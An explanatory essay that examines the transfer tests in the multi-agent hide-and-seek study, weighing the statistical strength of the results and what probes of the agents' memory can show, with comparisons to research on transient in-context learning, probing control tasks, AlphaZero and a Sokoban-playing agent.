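This is the worst possible score. A passive agent may do slightly better if a box happens to block some rays from the start. The best possible score is 0, but an agent can't reach it in practice because rays hit the cylinder while the agent is still building.

Suppose all the rays get through for the first 50 timesteps, 40 of them for the next 50, and none after that. The agent loses 5, then 2, then nothing, and scores −7. Another agent that blocks 60 rays after 50 timesteps but never blocks the rest would score −5 − 4 = −9. The scores are fairly close, but only the first agent has built a complete shelter. The final score depends on both how fast the agent works and how well it closes the gaps.

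In this test, unlike Construction from Blueprint, the agent chooses where to put the boxes. The rays converge on the cylinder, so a box blocks many more of them beside the cylinder than against the wall of the room. The agent can work this out gradually because each well-placed box improves the reward immediately, even while the rest of the cylinder is exposed.

In the game, a hider seen through a single gap gets the same penalty as one seen with no fort at all. The test subtracts only 0.001 per timestep for a gap that lets one ray through, or 0.15 over a whole episode. The game therefore gives the agent a much stronger incentive to close the last gap, but only if a seeker is there to look through it.

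A hider usually builds around itself and its teammates, so it can pull the boxes towards itself. In the test, the cylinder is in the middle and the agent has to work around it. The agent also has no interior walls to build against. In one sample game that Baker and colleagues illustrate, the hiders made a fort from two boxes and a wall. In an open room, the two boxes alone would leave much of the cylinder exposed.

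## What did the tests show, for finished agents and phase by phase?

At the end of training, the hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both baselines on three of the five tests. On the other two, at least one baseline matched or beat them. When the team also tested policies from earlier in training, the scores on different tests did not rise and fall together. The table gives the findings from the February 2020 revision of *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. The phases go from running and chasing (phase 1) to surf defence (phase 6).

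| Test | Finished agents | Policies from the six phases |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Slightly worse than count-based exploration | Phase 1 far better than all the others |
| Lock and Return | Slightly better than both baselines | Scores rise with every phase; phase 6 is 20% better than phase 1 |
| Sequential Lock | Slightly better than both baselines | Scores improve as training goes on |
| Construction from Blueprint | Slightly better than both baselines | Scores hardly follow the phases |
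| Shelter Construction | Same final score as training from scratch, but slightly slower to learn | Scores hardly follow the phases |

### The finished agents

On Lock and Return, Sequential Lock and Construction from Blueprint, the hide-and-seek policy learned faster than both baselines and reached a higher final score. Baker and colleagues call the lead slight, and OpenAI says in its post that hide-and-seek training "does not drastically improve performance or convergence time".

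Coming first on three tests out of five is weak evidence by itself. If the three policies were equally good and luck decided each test, the hide-and-seek policy would have a one in three chance of winning any given test, and would win three or more with a probability of

(40 + 10 + 1) / 243 ≈ 21%.

The case for a real benefit therefore depends on how large the leads are compared with the variation between repeated runs. The team ran each test three times, with different random seeds, and plotted the average with a 90% confidence interval. They used six seeds for Construction from Blueprint because its results varied more.

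Three seeds are too few to estimate an average precisely. Suppose three runs score 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The usual small-sample formula gives a 90% interval that extends 1.69 standard deviations either side of the average, from about 0.67 to 0.83. A second policy with an average of 0.80 and the same spread would have an interval from 0.72 to 0.88, which overlaps heavily with the first. With six seeds, the interval extends only 0.82 standard deviations each way, less than half as far. A slight lead on Construction from Blueprint could thus be easier to trust than an equally slight one on Lock and Return, unless the extra variation cancels the benefit of the extra seeds.

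The team also smoothed the curves with a moving average, so each plotted point includes some earlier results. This treats all policies alike, but it makes learning look steadier than it was and can hide short-lived differences.

The lead over count-based exploration is more interesting than the lead over training from scratch, but how much we can learn from it depends on what the exploration policy had practised. Baker and colleagues started the exploring agents and the objects in one quarter of the arena, to leave more to explore, and measured how far both moved. The agents moved most, and moved boxes most, when the count covered only box positions. Adding just the boxes' rotation and velocity substantially reduced box movement. With full observations, random network distillation did slightly better than counting.

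A policy that explored only box positions is a strong baseline because it has handled boxes constantly. A policy trained on the full observations would have much less practice with boxes, so outperforming it would be weaker evidence for the value of hide-and-seek.

Constant contact with boxes may also help explain why the exploration policy did better on Object Counting. An agent that earns its reward by moving boxes to new places benefits from tracking where they are. A hider does too, but only until it has built and locked a fort.

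In Shelter Construction, a policy with random initial parameters learned slightly faster than the finished hide-and-seek policy. This result would most surprise someone who had watched the finished hiders close themselves in with boxes, because the task is to close in a cylinder. The equal final scores are less informative, because all the policies may have become about as good at the task as the 150 timesteps allow. Baker and colleagues blame skills that are too entangled with the rest of the game to carry over, but scores alone can't confirm this.

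### Six policies, five tests

To compare the phases, Baker and colleagues tested a policy from each of the six phases on all five tasks, again with three seeds, for a total of 90 runs without the baseline. They kept the fine-tuning procedure, the reset of the last layers and the frozen network in Object Counting the same, so the scores can differ only because of what the policies had learned by then, or by chance.

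Someone who had watched the videos would probably have predicted that the construction scores would jump in phase 2, when the agents start building forts. They would have expected Sequential Lock to become easier with ramp use in phase 3, and Lock and Return with ramp defence in phase 4. They might also have expected Object Counting to improve with surf defence in phase 6. They would have expected the phase 1 policy to score lowest on every task, since its agents only run around.

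The phase 1 policy came last on Lock and Return. It did about as well as the policies from later phases on the construction tests, and far better than they did on Object Counting.

### Memory for a place

Lock and Return has the clearest trend, with the score rising at each phase and the phase 6 policy doing 20% better than the phase 1 policy. This is the only difference between phases that Baker and colleagues quantify. Scores on Sequential Lock also improve over the phases, though they don't claim that every phase beats the one before. They conclude that the agents' memory improves during training.

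However, a higher score on Lock and Return could have other causes. The agent in the earlier example spends 80 of its 120 timesteps on the journey and scores 52. An agent that scored 20% more would have 62, and it could gain those 10 points just by returning 10 timesteps sooner. It might do that by turning more sharply at doorways or finding the box with less searching, without remembering its starting point any better.

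A difference in reliability would have the same effect. If an agent gets back to its starting point in 80% of episodes and stays beside the locked box in the rest, it scores on average

0.8 × 52 + 0.2 × 8.5 = 43.3.

An agent that gets back every time scores 52, which is 20% more. An agent might get back more often because it remembers better or because it steers better. These figures are only illustrations, because the published 20% refers to rescaled scores, not raw rewards.

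We could separate the effects of memory and movement by recording where the agent stops and how fast it moves, as well as its total reward. An agent with better memory should stop closer to its starting point. A faster agent should take fewer timesteps per unit of distance, even on the way to the box, when it only has to remember where it has already searched. We could also mark the starting point so that the agent can see it. If the phase 6 policy still did 20% better, the advantage would have little to do with memory.

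The claim that memory improves is complicated by Object Counting, which the team also classes as a test of "cognition and memory" and on which scores were highest at the start. But the two tests use different kinds of memory. In Lock and Return the agent has to remember where it started, and in Object Counting it has to remember six moving objects. The first kind could improve while the second gets worse. It is therefore safer to conclude only that later policies are a better starting point for learning tasks in which an agent has to find its way around and come back.

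This improvement would have been hard to see in a video of the game. Hiders travel to the edge of the arena and back only from phase 4 onwards, and the test score was already rising before then. Their behaviour on those trips also depends on where the ramps are and how far away a good hiding place is, whereas the test gives every policy the same kind of journey.

### Construction without a trend

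Scores on the two construction tests had little relation to the training phase. Baker and colleagues were surprised that the phase 1 policy did comparably well, because its agents did not yet use objects as tools.

The phase 1 policy is in some ways a better baseline than either of the official ones. It has the same network as the later policies, trained in the same arena for the same reward, and played against opponents. It lacks the later training, including everything the agents learned about forts and ramps. If learning to build forts had given the policy a skill that survives the reset and helps with placing boxes, the phase 2 policy should have done clearly better than the phase 1 one.

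If a policy from before the first fort does about as well on Construction from Blueprint, the finished agents' slight lead there probably comes from something they learned earlier, rather than from hundreds of millions of games of building. They may have learned how to represent a scene with several boxes and walls, for example, or how to move around in it. On Lock and Return, by contrast, at least part of the finished agents' ability must have built up during the later phases.

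The tests found no trend across phases, but they could have missed a moderate one. With only six phases, a correlation between phase and score would have to exceed about 0.73 to be statistically significant even at a lenient 10% level. The problem is worst for Construction from Blueprint. Its results varied so much that the team doubled the number of seeds when comparing finished agents, but they used only three when comparing phases. This experiment would probably have missed a slight difference between an early policy and a late one. It would probably have detected a large jump in phase 2, which is what the videos would lead us to expect.

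### Is it the phase or the amount of training?

A policy from a later phase has learned more strategies, but it has also played more games. The steady improvement on Lock and Return could therefore come from learning ramp defence and box surfing, or from practice at steering through doorways over 458 million episodes.

The uneven spacing of the phases could help show whether the transfer score depends on the amount of practice or on each new strategy. Ramp defence (phase 4) appears only about 10 million episodes after ramp use (phase 3), while box surfing (phase 5) appears about 270 million episodes after ramp defence. If the score depends on practice, it should barely change between phases 3 and 4 and rise much more between phases 4 and 5. If each new strategy adds something of its own, the change from phase 3 to phase 4 could be as large as any other. But this comparison requires the exact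 age of each policy. The team sampled each one at some point during its phase, and two samples from a phase as long as ramp defence could be more than 200 million episodes apart.

It would be better to test several policies from within the ramp-defence phase. If the Lock and Return score rose from one to the next without a new strategy appearing, the strategies could not have caused that part of the rise.

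A further check would be to test a policy from the end of a training run that lasted just as long but went through fewer phases. Baker and colleagues already had such a run, which they had made for another purpose. When they gave the value function only what the agent itself could see, the agents never got past ramp use, the third phase, on the same computing budget. The comparison would be imperfect, since a poorer value function probably also slows learning in general, but the arena, the objects and the design of the policy would be the same.

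Some of their other runs stopped at an early phase because the arena varied less. With one hider against one seeker, all six phases appeared as long as the walls were random. Without interior walls, the same teams got no further than the second phase. These runs are less suitable as controls for Lock and Return, because agents that have never trained among rooms will have had less practice navigating them.

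A policy can also reach a phase without having mastered that phase's strategy. The hiders' reward continued to fall even after they discovered surf defence, the phase 6 strategy of locking every box. Baker and colleagues think this is because teams of one or two hiders often don't have time to lock them all. A "phase 6 policy" is therefore one whose hiders have begun trying to lock every box but in many games fail to finish.

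### What the three seeds can tell us

How far we can generalise from these results also depends on what the team repeated. They may have trained three separate sets of agents on hide-and-seek and taken one policy per phase from each, or they may have taken a single policy per phase and repeated only the test. The caption to the results refers to "a policy sampled at each of the six phases", which suggests the second but doesn't confirm it.

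If the team repeated only the test, the confidence intervals measure how much the outcome varies when the same policy learns the same task again. They don't show whether another population of agents, trained from new random parameters, would follow the same pattern, because there would be only one example of each phase.

This makes a large difference to the result for Lock and Return. If phase had no effect and the scores differed only through independent noise, all 720 possible orders of the six scores would be equally likely, so the chance of a perfect rise from phase 1 to phase 6 would be 1 in 720, or 0.14%. A chance that low would be strong evidence of a real trend.

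But policies from a single training run aren't independent, because each one developed from the one before. A network's usefulness for a particular test might drift up or down for reasons that have nothing to do with the strategies. If each of the five steps between phases is equally likely to go up or down, the chance of five rises in a row is

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 3%.

There were also five tests in which a steady rise would have attracted attention. If their scores drift independently, the chance of a perfect rise in at least one is about 15%. This rough estimate leaves out the improvement on Sequential Lock, which makes pure drift less plausible. The estimate is about a hundred times higher than 0.14% only because it uses different assumptions about where the policies came from and counts more tests.

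With three runs per policy, the 20% difference would be significant at the 10% level if the standard deviation between runs were below about 11%. This would show that these two policies differ, but not that phase 6 policies are generally better than phase 1 policies.

### The counting ability that disappeared

On Object Counting, the phase 1 policy performed "extremely well", according to Baker and colleagues, and much better than all the baselines and later policies. The finished agents did slightly worse than the exploration baseline. If the team had tested only the finished agents, they would have missed this earlier success and concluded that hide-and-seek is a rather poor way to learn to track hidden objects.

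The agents' counting score falls as their play grows more sophisticated, but neither the ability to count nor its loss is visible in the videos. In phase 1, the agents chase each other and ignore the boxes, and no part of the game becomes visibly worse when the ability disappears.

The phase 1 policy was much better than every later one, including the phase 2 policy, so most of the drop must have happened between those two samples. Ramp use, box surfing and surf defence all came too late to have caused it. At about the time of the drop, hiders began to move boxes deliberately and lock them in place.

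Baker and colleagues describe the ability as transient but don't explain why it went away. The explanations below are conjectures.

The game may have stopped rewarding the ability to keep track of objects that are out of sight. In phase 1, a seeker does better if it keeps track of hiders that run behind a wall, since they are likely to come out on the other side. A network that has learned to do this for hiders might also do it for boxes. Once hiders sit still in forts, there is less to follow, and boxes no longer move after the hiders lock them. A weakness of this idea is that the policy uses separate parameters to embed boxes and agents, so the ability would have to be in the attention layer or the LSTM, which process both. Repeating the test with agents in place of boxes could check the conjecture. If it is right, the phase 1 policy should count agents at least as well as boxes, and this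 ability should also decline when forts appear.

Alternatively, the information may still have been useful but been displaced by something more useful, because the LSTM can carry forward only a fixed number of values. From phase 2 on, a hider also has to keep track of a half-built fort, which might displace details about boxes moving elsewhere. The default model has only 1.6 million parameters, so this competition for space is at least conceivable. If this is the cause, a network with a larger LSTM should keep the ability for longer.

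The test may also have become less familiar to the policy. Boxes in Object Counting move by themselves, with no agent nearby. By phase 2, the policy has seen agents drag many boxes, and it may have come to rely on watching the agent to predict where a box is going. Having another agent drag the boxes in the test would fix this.

The policy may also have kept the information in a form that the small classifier can't read, in which case it never lost the ability. And if the team tested only one policy from phase 1, the high score may be peculiar to that policy. The gap is probably too large to be noise in the test, but another training run might never have produced a policy that counted so well. The first step would be to repeat the experiment with several training runs, because the other explanations are only worth pursuing if the loss happens again.

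### Other abilities that fade during training

Researchers have seen abilities appear and then disappear in transformers, the very different kind of network behind today's language models. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight images with their labels, followed by a ninth image that the network had to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth.

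The network could solve this task in two ways. It could find the matching character among the eight and copy its label, a simple form of in-context learning. Or it could memorize the labels of all 1,600 characters in its parameters, since each character had the same label throughout training. The researchers call this in-weights learning. Both methods give the right answer during training, so we can't tell from a perfect score which one the network uses.

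The researchers tested this by changing the inputs, much as DeepMind's researchers did when they separated the floor from the reward pill. In one test, the eight images showed two characters, and the researchers randomly assigned them the labels 0 and 1. Memorized labels didn't help, so a network could beat 50% only by copying from the context. In another test, none of the eight images matched the ninth, so only memorized labels could help.

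The ability to learn from context appeared, peaked and then faded, while the network slowly got better at answering from memory. Its error on the training task kept falling throughout. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million training steps. An earlier experiment with the same setup stopped after 500,000, before the ability peaked, so anyone who looked only at that period would have expected it to last.

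They then looked for the cause and found that a wider network kept the ability to learn from context for longer, but a deeper one didn't. Width might just make a network better at learning from context, so they also trained networks on data that could be solved only by memorization or only by learning from context. Width consistently improved memorization, but not learning from context. This suggests that the two methods were competing for space in the original experiment, and that extra width reduced the competition.

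A second set of experiments supports the same conclusion. The researchers applied weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero, to some parts of the network. Learning from context lasted longer when they applied it to the parts that probably store memorized labels, but still faded when they applied it only to the attention layers. Applying weight decay to the whole network could prevent the fading for as long as they trained, though the network then memorized very little.

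As with Object Counting, an ability disappeared while performance in training kept improving, and only a separate test revealed the loss. Both groups measured the ability without letting the network relearn its task. Singh and colleagues gave the network new inputs, and Baker and colleagues froze the policy. The loss therefore happened during the original training, not during the test.

Singh and colleagues drew their training data from the same source throughout, so a change in the task cannot have caused the network's ability to learn from context to fade. In hide-and-seek, the opponents keep changing, and an ability can become less useful because the other team starts to play differently. Learning from context was also a complete solution to the training task, as was the memorization that replaced it, whereas counting boxes was at most a by-product of a solution to hide-and-seek. The comparison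 shows that a network can lose an ability without any change in what it trains on. That makes competition inside the hide-and-seek network a reasonable conjecture, but doesn't show that it happened.

The transformer evidence is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. The researchers used small networks and two seeds per experiment, and did not test large language models, though they found the same fading when they replaced the images with word representations from a language model. The ability took longer to fade when there were more characters to learn or when some characters were much more common than others, and it never appeared when the data was extremely uneven.

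Researchers are still discussing why a network would first learn a general method and then drop it. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) examines this question in transformers that learn to solve linear regression problems from examples in the input. According to one earlier account it reviews, in-context learning, the general method, emerges because it is at first more accurate than memorization on classes the network has rarely seen. More training on those classes could explain why memorization eventually overtakes in-context learning.

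If the same idea applies to hide-and-seek, the phase 1 policy keeps general information about everything that moves because it has not yet learned which details affect the reward. With more games, it learns to keep only what helps it build a fort or get into one. The counting score should then fall gradually as the hiders get better at building forts, and stay high in a run in which forts never appear. Six policies are too few to track such a decline. Singh and colleagues could see a rise, a peak and a fall because they measured the network throughout its training, and Object Counting would be easy to repeat in this way. Testing policies saved every million episodes between phases 1 and 2 would show whether the ability fades as chasing does, drops suddenly when hiders start to lock boxes, or begins to decline before the first fort.

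## What does the object-counting test show about what the network represents?

The Object Counting score measures only how often a probe on the frozen policy's LSTM state gives the correct number of boxes that went left. The agent's actions don't affect it. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes the aim as finding out whether the agents have "a sense of object permanence", the knowledge that things still exist when they are out of sight. But the score is evidence about what is in the network's memory, and an agent with a perfect score might behave the same as one that scores at chance.

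The object-counting task tests memory well because once the boxes are behind the walls, the scene looks the same whether six went left or none did. The probe therefore can't rely on a memory that fades immediately.

### From a readable count to a used one

A classifier may be able to read the count even if the agent doesn't represent it, and the agent may represent the count without using it.

A probe can predict a count from the LSTM's state even if the network doesn't represent the count. Suppose the LSTM stores the direction each box went, but not a total. With enough training examples, the probe can learn to compute the total from the six stored directions, and it will predict the count as accurately as if the network had stored it.

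The network can also represent a count without using it. The LSTM's output goes to the three action heads. The probe is in effect a fourth head that the researchers add afterwards, and it may rely on numbers in that output that the other three give no weight. The phase 1 policy did best on the test, and it is the most likely to have such an unused count because its agents don't yet use boxes as tools. Knowing about a hidden box could still help them, since the box can block their way or give them cover, but nothing in their play shows that they use this information.

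A low score is also hard to interpret. An LSTM carries forward a cell state, where it stores information, and a hidden state, which is the part that a gate lets through to the rest of the network at each timestep. Baker and colleagues attached their probe to the hidden state, so it could miss a count that was stored in the cell state but blocked by the gate. The apparent loss of the ability after phase 1 might therefore be a change in what the gate lets through. Probing the cell states of the same policies would test this with little extra work.

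### What a random network can already do

A frozen policy with random parameters is the right baseline for this test because random parameters scramble the input without necessarily destroying the information in it, and a classifier can learn to recover that information.

Part of the counting may come from the network's structure, because the policy averages the embeddings of the objects it can see. Suppose all six boxes are in view and moving at speed 1, two to the left and four to the right. Their average velocity is (4 − 2)/6 = 1/3 to the right. Each possible count gives a different average, from 1 to the right if no boxes move left to 1 to the left if all of them do. The real case is less simple, since the embeddings contain more than velocity and the boxes may not all move at once. But a random network also does this averaging, so its score includes whatever the design alone contributes.

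The random network is less useful as a baseline for memory. At each timestep, an LSTM multiplies every number in its cell state by a factor between 0 and 1. If this factor is about 0.5 in an untrained network, only about a millionth of the original value remains after 20 timesteps, and later inputs will outweigh it. Training on almost anything that requires memory would raise the factor for some of the numbers. The phase 1 policy's large lead over the random network therefore shows that training helped, but not that the policy learned anything specific about boxes. A policy trained on a memory task without boxes would be a better baseline for testing that.

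Even a tie with a random network can be misleading. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on a language network called ELMo to predict each word's part of speech. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums, was right 96.6% of the time on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% of the time on an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings. A second task suggests that the two probes reached these similar scores in different ways, so the near tie doesn't show that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

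### Control tasks

In the second task, called a control task, the researchers gave every distinct word a random label from the same 45 used for parts of speech, and kept that label wherever the word appeared. The labels had no linguistic meaning, so a probe could do well only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

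On ELMo's first layer, the results depended heavily on the probe:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe learned meaningless labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what the network represents. When the researchers made the probe's hidden layer much smaller, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy on the real task hardly changed.

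The two networks that had seemed equal also differed in selectivity, which was 31.4 for ELMo's second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang argue that the untrained network makes individual words easier to recognise, so the probe can rely on memorizing them. Words are harder to recognise from the second layer, so a probe that does equally well there must be relying more on what ELMo has learned.

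Baker and colleagues report no control task. Their probe feeds the LSTM state of 256 numbers into a layer of 64 units, which gives it about 17,000 parameters. That is enough for the probe to do some of the counting itself, so a linear probe's results would be easier to interpret.

A control task for counting could number the six boxes by starting position and give each of the 64 possible patterns of lefts and rights a random label from 0 to 6, with each label as common as that number is among the real counts. If the network stored only the total, a probe could do well on the real task but would do badly on the control. It could do well on both if the network stored every box's direction.

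In that last case, low selectivity would reflect what the network has stored as well as what the probe can memorize. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection to control tasks in general, which rely on the assumption that a representation can't contain the random labels and that the probe alone must have learned them. The paper's own probing method reached 74.48% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective method in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper suggested it was the most selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controlled baselines but criticises how Hewitt and Liang build theirs. Their control task always gives "love" the same label, although the word can be a noun or a verb in real English, so the best strategy for the task is pure memorization.

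Researchers still use control tasks despite these objections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, recommends them because high accuracy may reflect the probe's capacity. It treats low selectivity only as a sign that we can't tell what the probe has exploited.

A probe can also score well by detecting a side effect of how the researchers collected the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with this problem in language models. Its probes predicted whether transplanting an internal state from a written chain of reasoning would succeed. Transplants from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All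 50 probes in the main analysis beat these controls, so they must have used information besides position.

In Object Counting, the probe might infer the count partly from timing. If the boxes had further to go on the left than on the right, the last box would tend to disappear later when more boxes went left, so the probe could estimate the count from how long the scene had been empty. To check this, researchers could shuffle the counts among episodes in which the last box disappeared at the same timestep. A probe trained on the shuffled counts could learn only from timing, so its accuracy would show how much timing helps.

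### Object permanence or a running tally?

Even if the probe passes all these checks, we still wouldn't know whether the network represents six hidden boxes. It could count the boxes as they leave and store only the total after the last one disappears. Storing that total is no harder in principle than remembering a number on a sign, and it doesn't require any information about whether the boxes still exist.

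The original test can't distinguish these possibilities because nothing happens to the boxes after they disappear, so the tally always matches the number behind the wall. To make the two differ, researchers could train the probe on ordinary episodes, keep it fixed, and then show the frozen policy new episodes. In these, four boxes would go left and two would go right, and then two of the boxes on the left would come back into view. Those two would cross to the right and disappear there in half of the episodes, and go back behind the left wall in the other half.

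There are at least three things the network might be tracking: how many times a box has disappeared on the left, the balance between disappearances on the left and on the right, or how many boxes are on the left now. In the ordinary episodes all three lead to the same answer, but here they don't:

| What the two boxes do | Disappearances on the left | Balance of left and right | Boxes on the left now |
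|---|---|---|---|
| Cross to the right | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Go back to the left | 6 | 5 | 4 |

In the middle column, the probe should answer three if two boxes cross. Each side then has four disappearances, and an even balance in an ordinary episode means three boxes on the left. If the two boxes go back instead, the left has six disappearances and the right has two. An ordinary episode has this difference of four when five boxes go left and one goes right, so the probe should answer five.

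If the probe predicted about two in the first kind of episode and four in the second, the network would be keeping track of the hidden boxes, at least in the sense that it removes a box from one side when it reappears. Predictions that matched none of the columns would be harder to interpret, because the extra movement might put the LSTM into a state that was not in the probe's training data.

This variant still doesn't show whether the network represents where a hidden box is. To test this, researchers could train a probe to read the positions of visible boxes, then apply it while a box moves behind a wall at a steady speed. A stored count would not change as the box moved. If the probe's output kept tracking the box, the network would be representing hidden boxes in much the same way as visible ones.

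### Agents that hide objects

Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues (2019) tested object permanence more directly in *Artificial Agents Learn Flexible Visual Representations by Playing a Hiding Game*. Their agents played cache, in which one agent hides a household object, such as a cup or a tomato, and another looks for it. The game took place in detailed simulations of indoor rooms, and the agents worked from images rather than lists of objects and positions.

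The researchers let a seeking agent search until it found the object. They then turned the agent away by 90 degrees twice in the same direction, removing the object from view after the first turn to ensure the agent couldn't see it. They also replayed each episode with the same actions but with the object invisible from the start. They used a linear classifier to predict from the agent's memory which version the agent had experienced. After both turns, the classifier was correct 89.43% of the time (± 2.35 points).

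The replay makes this result convincing evidence of memory, because the room and the agent's route and turns are the same in both versions. The classifier's accuracy therefore can't come from those cues, and chance accuracy is only 50%. But the agent might remember only that it saw the cup, without representing that the cup is still there. A seeking agent's goal in the game is to find the object, so we would expect its memory to keep some trace of seeing it.

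Unlike Baker and colleagues, Weihs and colleagues also checked the agent's behaviour. After the two turns, the object was directly behind the agent, so turning either way would have brought it back into view equally quickly. An agent that had seen the object was significantly more likely to turn back the way it had come than the agent in the replay. The difference in log-odds was 0.14, with a margin of 0.034. If the agent in the replay turned back half the time, the agent that had seen the object would have done so about 53.5% of the time.

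A classifier could read the memory with nearly 90% accuracy, but the memory's effect on the agent's next turn was only a few percentage points. Weihs and colleagues take the turn as evidence that the agent can act on its understanding of object permanence. The effect is real, but a general tendency to return to where something important happened would also explain it.

"Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula" compares its agents with infants, who show some appreciation of object permanence from about two and a half months but struggle to act on it until about nine months. Whether or not the agents develop similarly, the comparison illustrates why a test of what they represent needs to be paired with a separate test of whether they can use it.

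Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether a network tracks a hidden object's position. An agent moved an object behind a row of books, and the classifier had to predict where the object was in the image while the books hid it. The classifier was 9.9 points more accurate with access to the agent's memory than with a representation of the current image alone. Even without memory, it could make a good guess because the image limits where something could be hidden. However, the agent itself moved the object, so its memory of its own actions might have been enough to work out the position. Object Counting avoids this problem because the agent has no control over the boxes.

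### Does counting have anything to do with tool use?

Baker and colleagues conjecture that performance on Object Counting depends on factors that may not be strongly related to skills such as navigation and tool use. Their evidence comes from the three versions of count-based exploration, which differed in how much detail the state included. Agents trained with more detailed states became less skilled at moving boxes but did better on Object Counting.

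So the exploring agents' extensive experience with boxes probably doesn't explain why they did better than the hide-and-seek agents on this test. If handling boxes taught a policy to keep track of them, the most skilled explorers should have done best.

The conjecture fits the results from hide-and-seek, where the policy from before tool use counted best. But it may be too weak, because more skilled policies repeatedly counted worse, and we would expect no consistent pattern if counting and skill were unrelated. Competition for space in the LSTM would produce such a pattern. However, there are few policies to compare, and three versions of exploration would rank in exactly the reverse order of skill by chance one time in six.

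The exploration policies with the full observations also trained in groups of one to three agents, while the others trained alone. An agent on its own rarely sees a box move unless it moves the box itself. In a group, it also sees others move boxes, which is closer to Object Counting. This might explain why the least skilled policy counted best, though not the difference between the two versions that trained alone.

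If Baker and colleagues are right, the drop after phase 1 doesn't mean the agents lost anything they needed for the game. A high score would also be a poor predictor of which agents will learn to use tools.

### Following a concept through training, and changing it

Two other studies of game-playing agents have stronger designs. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed the network of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns chess by playing against itself, for a broad range of human chess concepts. They mapped when each concept appeared during training and in which parts of the network. They also analysed how AlphaZero's opening play changed, with help from the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

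Baker and colleagues probed for one concept in one part of the network, at six points in training. A map of concepts like the one for AlphaZero could show whether related information, such as the position of a single hidden box, disappeared along with the count. But such a map shows only what a probe can read. A concept may appear at the same time as a new style of play without the program using it to choose its moves.

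*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether a network uses the information it represents, by changing that information inside the network. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push four boxes onto four targets and can make the puzzle unsolvable with a careless push. The agent's memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. They trained other probes to predict, also for each square, the directions in which the agent would push boxes.

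These probes had only 160 parameters each, so they had little capacity to work out a plan themselves. The researchers also trained similar probes on the board as the agent sees it. Probes trained on the agent's memory did far better, so the memory must contain information about future moves that a small probe can't get from the board.

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. A linear probe uses a different vector of 32 numbers to detect each possible answer. The researchers added the vector for "never" to the agent's memory of squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to its memory of the start of the long one. If the agent used this part of its memory as a plan, it should now take the long route. For comparison, they did the same with random vectors of similar size.

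| What the researchers tried to redirect | Success with the probes' vectors | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the three layers, and the evidence is strongest in the last, where the probes' vectors redirected boxes in 80.6% of cases and random vectors did so in 4.1%. It is weaker for boxes in the first layer, where the rates were 56.2% and 31.5%. Success with random vectors also varied widely between sets, so some must have disrupted the agent in ways that happened to send it along the long route. But the overall pattern would be hard to explain if the agent didn't use the information the probes found.

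Bush and colleagues also tested checkpoints from every million steps of the agent's first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read the plans at a checkpoint, the more extra puzzles the agent solved when the researchers made it wait five timesteps before moving. The agent could use that time only to compute, so the result links the plans the probes read to a change in what the agent could do. Object Counting has no such measure of behaviour to compare with the probe's score.

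Doing the same with the hide-and-seek agents would be harder, because their LSTM state isn't laid out like the arena. The count is also a poor target, since it's hard to say what an agent should do differently if it remembers four boxes on the left instead of three. The side on which a single box is hidden would be a better target. Researchers could let a hider from the fort-building phase watch the only loose box disappear behind the left wall, add the vector for "right" to its LSTM state, and see whether it goes right to fetch the box. Phase 1 agents have no reason to fetch boxes, but seekers do chase hiders, so a phase 1 seeker could watch a hider disappear behind the left wall instead.

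## Why did fort building, plain to see in play, not show up in the construction tests?

OpenAI says it knows from watching the agents that they have a "latent skill" for moving objects precisely enough to build a shelter. Yet hide-and-seek training gave them only a slight advantage on Construction from Blueprint, and on Shelter Construction the finished agents learned a little more slowly than a network with random parameters. OpenAI's claim is about learning speed, since it says the agents can't use the skill elsewhere when they train on few samples.

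Either the agents had a general skill the tests failed to bring out, or the skill people saw on video was narrower than it looked.

### Entangled skills

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* attributes this to the agents having learned representations of skills that are "entangled and difficult to fine-tune". The paper doesn't define "entangled", but the term usually means that the same numbers inside a network serve several purposes, so training can't adjust them for one purpose without disturbing the others.

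A hider could build in two separate steps, first picking a spot and then dragging a box there. In a new task, it would only have to change how it picks the spot, and the dragging would carry over. Another hider's network might instead work out each push directly from where the seekers are, how much preparation time is left and where the nearest wall stands. It might build equally good forts, but it would have no separate dragging step to carry over. The construction tests have no seekers, and the preparation input is stuck at 0, so this second hider would lack much of the information it uses to build.

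Baker and colleagues also distinguish features (ways of representing a scene) from skills (ways of acting in it). They conjecture that hide-and-seek training helped on three of the tests because the agents reused features. To beat the baselines on the other two, the agents would have had to reuse skills, which is much harder.

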